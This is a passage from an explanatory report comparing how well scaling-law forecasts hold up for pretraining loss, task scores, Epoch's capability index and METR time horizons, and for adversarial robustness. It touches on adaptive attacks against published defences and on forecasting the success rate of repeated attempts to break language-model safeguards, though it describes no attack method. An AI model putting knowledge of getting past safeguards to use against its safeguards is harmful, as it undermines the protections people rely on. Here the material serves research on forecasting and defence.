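where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the irreducible loss. Bartoldson and colleagues adapted this formula to robust classifiers by adding the quality of the data.

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published the first widely used laws of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They recommended using most of any extra computation to make the model larger. With ten times the computation, a developer would make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow equally,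 by about 3.2 times each. They used this result to build Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. It outperformed a model four times its size that had used about the same computation.

The two teams disagreed mainly because of technical choices. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) summarises two investigations of the disagreement. One traced it to how the teams counted the last layer's computation, how long they warmed up each run, and whether they tuned the optimizer separately for each model size. The other attributed much of it to Kaplan's team leaving some parameters out of the count. The same paper varied the Chinchilla analysis in several ways and found its recommendations robust to these changes.

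### The Chinchilla refit

The advice was sound, but one of the three methods behind it contained an error. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 245 of the training runs from the positions and colours of points in a published graph. They set aside five outliers and refitted the formula, which gave an irreducible loss of 1.82 instead of the original 1.69. The best ratio of training tokens to parameters for a model of Chinchilla's size fell from about 70 to about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had used.

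The original confidence intervals were also far too narrow. For the exponent that describes how fast the model should grow with the compute budget, Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues found an interval about 50 times wider. Because statistical error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, the original precision would have required about 600,000 runs, and Hoffmann's team probably had fewer than 500.

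Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed the cause. Their program averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the result so small that the search for the best parameters stopped early. This happened in every bootstrap refit, so the parameters barely moved from their starting values. The refits therefore gave similar results, which made the estimate look precise. A bootstrap can make an estimate look more precise than it is if the search inside it doesn't work.

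The published paper added another error by rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens.

The unrounded parameters of both fits show how the correction changes a cost forecast. The table assumes the best split between model size and data, and the usual 6 operations per parameter per token.

| Target loss | Original fit (FLOP) | Refit (FLOP) | Refit ÷ original |
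|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 9.5 × 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 1.1 |
| 2.0 | 7.8 × 10^22 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 3 |
| 1.9 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 |
| 1.8 | 7.2 × 10^25 | never | – |

The CIFAR-10 forecasts show the same pattern. The fits agree where there are data and diverge near the floor, until one of them predicts that no finite compute budget is enough. Even that prediction is uncertain, because the refit's floor has a standard error of 0.03. At Chinchilla's own budget, the predicted losses are 1.92 and 1.97, a difference of less than 3%. Language-model forecasts have a good reputation partly because people usually use them to predict the loss at a given budget, which is easier than predicting the budget needed to reach a given loss.

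According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a power law with a floor to smaller models trained in the same way. It made the prediction shortly after the large run began, without using any partial results, and the prediction was accurate. This is stronger evidence than a back-test, because nobody could have adjusted the formula to fit the result. The largest comparable test for robust classifiers extrapolated by a factor of about six.

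### From loss to task scores

Few people care about loss itself, so forecasters add a second step. They use small models to fit a curve relating loss to the score on a task, then use that curve to predict the large model's score from its predicted loss.

Errors in the first step carry over into the second. Suppose the log-odds of a correct answer rise by 1 for every 0.1 drop in loss (an invented figure). If one Chinchilla fit then implies a score of 50% at Chinchilla's budget, the other implies about 64%.

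The second curve can also be irregular. If a problem takes ten steps and the model must get every one right, improving its accuracy per step from 80% to 90% raises its score from 11% to 35%, and reaching 99% raises the score to 90%. Steady progress on each step then looks like a sudden jump in the final score. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of such methods, concludes that a better choice of metric removes some of these irregularities but not all of them. Performance on some tasks falls as models grow, and on others it falls before it improves.

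In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found that a linear law fitted closely in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. The other 61% might still be predictable with a different curve, but a forecaster with only small models may not know which curve to use.

OpenAI had similarly mixed results with GPT-4. It predicted the model's pass rate on a selection of programming problems from models that used at most a thousandth of the computation. It did this with a power law for −log(pass rate), the same form that Hughes and colleagues later used for attack success. But GPT-4 reversed the trend on one test where larger models had been doing worse.

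Loss is more closely linked to ability when the training text stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that models trained on the same text to the same loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or the way they divide text into tokens. Commercial developers often change their training text and follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Kaplan notes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but reinforcement learning doesn't affect that loss.

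A two-step forecast based only on loss can miss large differences in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, so such a forecast would have predicted almost no difference between them, but they scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

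### Fits across public models

Outsiders rarely know a commercial model's loss or computation, but they can see its test scores. Epoch AI, a research group, combines these into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using the approach of Ho and colleagues described earlier. The model behind it is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s·(c − d)))

where c is a model's ability, d is a benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply that benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. The fit finds all these values together. It can therefore compare two models that never took the same test, provided other models link their tests.

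GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150 on this scale, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, scores 158.6. At that pace, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 would equal about a year and a half of progress at the frontier, assuming Lorica's figures are on the same scale. The uncertainty intervals typically extend 2 to 3 points on either side of a score, so the index shows the trend over a year much more reliably than the order of two neighbouring releases.

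A forecaster can extend the trend in the index, but its slope has changed. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of its four capability measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth measure, built from a programming test that allows only five submissions and no outside tools, followed a single straight line, possibly because developers hadn't aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions.

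People disagree even about how many times progress has accelerated. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024 and now covers later models, nostalgebraist argues that the slope of each leading company's trend roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. On this reading, Anthropic's trend steepened later because the company made the same change in training methods later. Someone who took this as a second acceleration of the whole field would project too much progress.

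### Time horizons

The best-known trend over time comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It measures the length of task a model can complete, in terms of how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
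2. An AI model attempts the tasks several times each, and METR fits its chance of success as 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s). Here t is the human time and s is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
3. The fitted h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.
4. METR plots the horizons against release dates and fits an exponential.

The original analysis found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown by a factor of 3.3 a year. METR had noted that the pace since 2024 might be faster, but it had only six data points. According to *METR Time Horizons*, data from later models confirmed the faster pace, with horizons doubling about every three and a half months, or growing about tenfold a year.

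Changing the tasks also changes the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks had a slightly different mix of difficulty. The 228 tasks also come from about 80 families (METR, 2026), so they carry less information than 228 independent tasks would.

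The data are weakest for long tasks. Only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more had measured human times. Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how errors in the human task times affect the trend. An error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all horizons equally doesn't change their growth rate. The main untested risk is an error that grows with task length, which could happen if METR's stronger testers did the harder tasks.

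However, equal multiples of task length aren't equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data with a flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI models hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models crossed most of that flat stretch as time horizons grew from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 60 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, so some of the growth in those years may have required little improvement in capability.

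In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Extending the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts that a new model had reached about 12 hours by March, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She judged her forecast much too low and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December.

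The latest measurement is closer to the forecast Cotra abandoned. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. They used new, harder tasks because METR considered readings above 16 hours unreliable on the old ones. Their results are therefore only loosely comparable with either forecast, and Cotra may still be right about the older kind of task.

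A correct forecast of the horizon might still mislead people about ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with figures OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is about a year and a half of progress. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real work and that AI agents do worse on messy ones. These ratios mostly measure how different the two kinds of task are, so they don't show that the trend is wrong for METR's own tasks.

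### Loss speeds up in 2026

Even loss has now departed from its earlier trend. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss and proposed it as a measure that developers could share. The figures come from held-out code, so they aren't comparable with Chinchilla's. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the best recent models.

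Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the record of 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A forecast extending the earlier line would have put the time needed for a fall of 0.1 at four and a half years, when it takes less than eight months at the new rate.

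This doesn't refute the scaling laws for loss, because the horizontal axis of OpenAI's graph is the date. A scaling law predicts how loss falls with computation under a fixed recipe, and OpenAI changed both the amount of computation and the recipe. Raschka would like to see the same graph plotted against training FLOP, which would show how much of the break came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

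gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a fairly ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity within a few months. If that is right, the steep line is a period of catching up and will flatten. If AI systems are now speeding up the research, as some forecasters believe, it may not. Thirteen points can't settle this, and few of them fall after the break.

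The measurement may also have problems. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for this. OpenAI also admits that the held-out dataset is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact, but the blog's author doubts it.

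The same data show that loss and ability can be only loosely related. Loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, while abilities improved greatly. Loss then fell sharply, but two capability indexes, ECI and METR's MCI, showed no matching change in trend. Loss doesn't measure how much a model gains from writing longer answers, and METR's tentative explanation, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in this gain.

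### The two kinds of forecast compared

The first two rows of the table are robustness forecasts and the other three are capability forecasts.

| Forecast | Quantity predicted | Data behind the fit | Largest extrapolation tested | Typical error | What can shift the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust training | Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 | 28 runs over about three orders of magnitude of computation | 6 times the computation | 1 point of accuracy, or 2.5 times the cost | Training data, architecture, a stronger attack |
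| Repeated attacks | Share of targets broken | 100 attempts on each of 159 requests | 10 times the attempts (100 times on two small models) | 1.7 points at 10 times | A new attack, new safeguards, the judge, the list of targets |
| Pretraining loss | Average error in predicting text | Over 400 runs, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters (Chinchilla) | 10,000 times the computation (GPT-4) | Very small for GPT-4 | Training text, optimizer settings, new algorithms |
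| Task score from loss | Score on a benchmark | Varies between studies | 1,000 times the computation (GPT-4 on programming) | Close linear fit in only 39% of cases | Training text, the metric, reinforcement learning |
| Time horizon | Task length with 50% success | 228 tasks, 14 models (January 2026) | About 5 times the horizon, in under a year | Horizons uncertain by about a factor of 2 | The choice of tasks, new training methods |

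The rows for GPT-4 are single successes that a company chose to publish, so they show that accurate forecasts are possible but not that they are typical. The table also compares extrapolations measured in different units, and a factor of ten in computation is not equivalent to a factor of ten in attempts or task length.

Subject to those limits, robustness forecasts have clearly held up only over shorter extrapolations than forecasts of pretraining loss have. Several differences between the fields could explain this, some better supported by evidence than others.

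### An opponent who adapts

An opponent who adapts can invalidate a robustness forecast, as Nasr and colleagues showed by designing attacks for published defences. This doesn't happen to a loss forecast, because nobody rewrites the held-out text to make the model fail.

The difference is smaller for adversarially trained image classifiers, because new attacks have lowered their measured accuracy much less. Adapting attackers therefore explain the failures of language-model defences much better than they explain the uncertainty about CIFAR-10.

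If governments or companies used capability measures as limits, developers could try to get around them, much as attackers try to get around a model's defenses. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that a developer could build a very capable model that scores badly on loss. Their example is a model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text poorly but could still be highly capable. A limit on loss would also give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't capture. Developers would then have an incentive to break the relationship between loss and capability described by a curve fitted before the limit.

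### Worst cases and averages

Rare outcomes are also well known to be harder to forecast than averages. A language model's loss is an average over many tokens, so a few strange ones hardly matter. In a survival curve, however, the last few requests determine the cost of reaching 95% success.

But capability forecasters face the same difficulty, so it comes from the kind of quantity being estimated rather than from the attacks. METR doesn't report the task length at which models succeed 99% of the time. It says that measuring this would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. In a set of 228 tasks, a 1% failure rate is about two failures, so two broken tasks would double the apparent rate.

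A worst-case measure can still vary smoothly. Robust accuracy is based on the worst change to each image, but it is averaged over 10,000 images, which may be why the CIFAR-10 formula predicted the record-setting model's robust accuracy so well.

### Flatter curves

In the best-documented comparison, the robustness curve is flatter than the Chinchilla curve. Halving the gap above the floor takes about 370 times more computation in the main CIFAR-10 fit, compared with 88 times in the Chinchilla formula with its original parameters and 49 times with the refit parameters. Small errors therefore distort the CIFAR-10 forecast more.

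This comparison covers only one image dataset and one body of text, so it is plausible but not established that robustness curves are flatter in general. Curves for repeated attacks vary too much to support any rule.

A forecast is less sensitive to errors when the curve is steep, as it is for time horizons. Suppose models have a time horizon of 27 hours in November 2026. Reaching 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, would take 2.6 doublings, or about nine months at the current pace and 18 months at the old pace of one doubling every seven months. If the starting horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the date moves by about four months at the current pace. By contrast, adding a few omitted runs to the CIFAR-10 fit multiplied the predicted cost of 88% accuracy by 50.

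### A disputed ceiling

Forecasters in both fields are uncertain about the ceiling. The 2020 scaling laws for language models had no floor on loss, the Chinchilla paper put it at 1.69, and the refit put it at 1.82. According to Larsen and colleagues, OpenAI's post lists an unknown floor as one of four problems with its own proposal. METR avoids fitting its time horizons with curves that level off for a related reason. Such curves look like exponentials at first, so small changes in early data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

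The important difference is how close the target is to the highest score the formula allows. The human score on CIFAR-10 is almost exactly at that limit, where the forecast cost is most sensitive. Most capability forecasts have targets well within the range their curve allows, or use measures with no natural maximum.

This could change if developers adopt loss as a shared measure. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Assuming the slope of the Chinchilla refit, lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 with a fixed recipe would take about 25 times more computation if the floor for this dataset is 0.60, and about 290 times more if it is 0.65. Both floors are invented, but nobody outside OpenAI has the data to rule out either.

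### Fewer large runs

Robust training has fewer large runs. The largest robust CIFAR-10 classifiers used about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, while the largest language models have used more than ten thousand times as much. Language model developers also get regular chances to correct their scaling curves. Davidson thinks that AI companies probably measure the progress of their algorithms every few months. If so, each forecast only has to reach the next generation of models, and developers soon discover techniques that work only at large scale. By contrast, nobody appears to have published a larger robust classifier since 2025.

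This shortage plausibly makes the forecasts worse, but that hasn't been established. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from small runs, so small runs can be enough when one team keeps its training recipe fixed. Attack forecasts have far more data because each attempt takes little compute. Researchers have made millions of attempts, yet predictions for the hardest targets remain poor. More large training runs would help to locate the CIFAR-10 floor, but more data of the same kind wouldn't keep any forecast accurate if a new attack appeared.

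### The recipe, and what the loss means

Both kinds of forecast depend on the training recipe. In 2023, better data and longer training raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 far above the existing curve. OpenAI's loss similarly departed from its three-year trend in 2026. In each case, people used data from one training recipe to predict results for a period in which the recipe changed. The GPT-4 forecast avoided this problem because OpenAI trained the small models and the large one with the same recipe, only months apart.

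Converting loss into an outcome is also difficult in both fields, but in different ways. For CIFAR-10, the conversion may not hold at losses that nobody has reached. For language models, it can fail even within the measured range, as it did for GPT-4o and o3. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A robustness forecaster at least knows which outcome to predict, because the attack and the test set define it in advance.
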